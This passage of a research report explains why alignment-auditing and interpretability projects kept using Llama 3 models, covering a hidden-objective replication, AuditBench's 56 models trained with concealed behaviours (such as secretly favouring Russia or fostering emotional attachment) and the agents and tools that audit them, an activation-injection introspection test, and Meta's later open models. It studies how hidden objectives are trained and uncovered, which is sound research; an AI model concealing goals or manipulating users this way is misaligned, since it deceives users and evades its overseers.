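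The same two prompting tricks had revealed something about the secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's original model, but they almost never worked on the Llama copy. The team also changed the training method, so this result can't show that secrets are harder to extract from Llama.

### AuditBench

The hidden-objective model was a single test case. In early 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, which produced 56 models. Some of the models secretly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and others try to make users emotionally attached to them.

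An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. The agent could talk to the model in every set-up, and in 12 of the 13 it also had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. It did so in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. This tool did not use the target model's internals.

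Five of the tools did use the internals, and they depended on Llama to different degrees:

| White-box tool | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards honesty | activations from the model itself | lowered success to 22.3% |
| Steering towards confession | activations from the model itself | helped on some behaviours |
| Logit lens, which turns activations midway through the model into likely next words | the model's own output layer | little benefit |
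| SAEs | SAEs and feature labels made for that model | little benefit overall |
| Activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in words | training on that model's activations | helped on some behaviours |

The SAEs were again Goodfire's, and they helped in one case. On one version of a model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs without tools and in eight with the SAEs, which showed active features for AI governance and regulation. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that only sent text to the model. The SAEs added little to the results, though they may well have been a reason to use Llama.

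The paper doesn't explain the choice of base model either. The team repeated the suite on a smaller Qwen3 model, identified as Qwen3 14B in the paper but as Qwen3-32B in a summary that Sheshadri and colleagues published on Anthropic's alignment blog in March. Like the Llama models, the Qwen models showed the intended behaviours and rarely confessed to them.

The team did not run the investigating agent on the Qwen copies, and acknowledges that the best tools for auditing Llama may not be the best for Qwen. Cost may have been the reason, since the agent ran 16 times on each of the 56 models in all 13 set-ups, or 11,648 times in total. Any difference in results between the Qwen and Llama copies would also have been hard to interpret, because the Qwen copies are less than half the size.

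### Demand for the largest Llama models

Around November 2025, Neuronpedia announced support for Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand" in an update titled *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. It was the largest model the site had hosted. Without running the model on their own GPUs, users could submit text and see which features in Goodfire's SAE were active, and later they could also use those features to steer the model.

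Neuronpedia said the timing was right for ICLR rebuttals, when authors answer their reviewers and often add experiments, so some of the demand for Llama probably came from projects that had chosen it months before. Neuronpedia gave no figures for that demand, and the same update added tools for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 4B, so its users were not all asking for Llama.

One researcher chose an even larger Llama. In 2026 Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, reported that Claude models could sometimes detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the change, named the concept, did both before its own text could give the answer away, and remained coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at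 the best settings.

An independent researcher then tested whether any large chat model could do the same. Claude's weights are not public, so the researcher used Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, guessing that it was the open-weight model closest in size to Opus, whose size Anthropic doesn't disclose. Llama succeeded in none of 400 trials, which used two concepts (love and writing in capitals) at five strengths. With a weak change, it wrote normally and didn't mention the concept. With a strong one, it named the concept but wrote nonsense.

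The failure is only weak evidence about Llama. Lindsey had tested many more concepts, and the researcher could afford to rent only eight 80 GB GPUs. Together these hold 640 GB, so the 810 GB model had to run at 8-bit precision, and the rounding may have disturbed the activations. The budget also ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which has more parameters but takes 671 GB even at 8 bits.

### Large dense models or existing tools?

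These projects may have stayed on Llama 3 because it offered dense models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, while the largest dense Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models have 32 and 27 billion. Researchers may also have wanted to use the SAEs, code and model organisms that already existed for Llama.

Size clearly explains the introspection experiment. The researcher stated it as the reason, and the method needed no tools made specifically for Llama.

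For the 70B model, size is a less convincing explanation. A team that wanted only a dense model of that size could have used Qwen2.5 72B. AuditBench's Qwen copies also show that the hidden behaviours can be trained into a much smaller model. Yet AuditBench compared auditing tools only on Llama 3.3 70B, the model for which Goodfire had made SAEs. Neuronpedia built its support for the model on the same SAEs, and the hidden-objective team used them too.

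This pattern fits the tools explanation better but doesn't prove it. The SAEs were only one of AuditBench's 12 tools, and the team could have left them out. The two model-organism projects also aren't independent evidence, because Sheshadri, Marks and Wang worked on both and may have kept a set-up that worked. Size probably also had an indirect effect, if Goodfire picked the 70B model because it was unusually capable for an open model.

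Gemma Scope 2 would have been a better test of the two explanations if it had come out earlier. It has SAEs for every layer of a 27B chat model, whereas Goodfire's cover one layer of the 70B Llama. New auditing projects should move to Gemma 3 27B if tools matter most, and stay on Llama if size does. But the hidden-objective replication came out a week before Gemma Scope 2, and AuditBench about two months after it, so both teams had almost certainly chosen their model before Gemma Scope 2 was released.

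AuditBench has since given researchers another reason to use Llama. Anyone who wants to compare a new auditing tool with the 12 already tested has to run Llama 3.3 70B. Trying out a method on the Qwen copies takes less compute, but they have no comparable results, and Qwen-Scope has no SAEs for either the 14B or the 32B model.

### Meta's open models after Llama 4

Meta released a newer dense open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It has about 30 billion parameters, including an image encoder of nearly 2 billion, and its Apache 2.0 licence has no exclusion for Europe. By December 2026, Meta had apparently not released a successor to Llama 3.1 8B.

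Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), says the company went back to a dense design because it wanted a model that people could run on their own computers, within 32 gigabytes of GPU memory. The developers trained test models to compare a dense design with two MoE designs that would take up the same memory. For the computing time they had, training was 2 to 2.5 times as efficient with the dense design. Small research groups had run into the same memory problem with Llama 4.

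Muse Glimmer's weights take about 59 GB at normal precision. Hugging Face found that one 80 GB GPU is enough to run the model or fine-tune it with LoRA, while full fine-tuning needs eight. Users can choose from four reasoning strengths, which allows some of the same comparisons as Qwen3, although the model still reasons a little at the lowest setting. In Meta's own tests, it scored about the same as Qwen3.6 27B on mathematics and science questions, much better on tool use, and worse on some programming tasks.

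A group with one good GPU could therefore start a project on a current Meta model again, more than a year after many had turned to Qwen. The model was still too large for a student's 24 GB graphics card, at least at normal precision. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page on Hugging Face lists compressed copies and an add-on that speeds up generation, but no smaller size, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series included dense 2B and 9B models. Meta also doesn't seem to offer separate base and chat versions, as it did for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

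Meta's other recent models don't fill the gap. Muse Spark Open, which Meta presented in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion per token. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would fill 21 GPUs of 80 GB each. Muse Ember, which Meta introduced that November in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), is a commercial service, and TrustList's product listing *Muse Ember* (2026) found no mention of open weights on Meta's page.

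Llama Scope and AuditBench's hidden behaviours don't carry over to Muse Glimmer, Meta's newer model. Researchers who stayed on Llama 3 for its tools and model organisms would have to give them up to use Muse Glimmer, just as they would if they moved to Qwen or Gemma.
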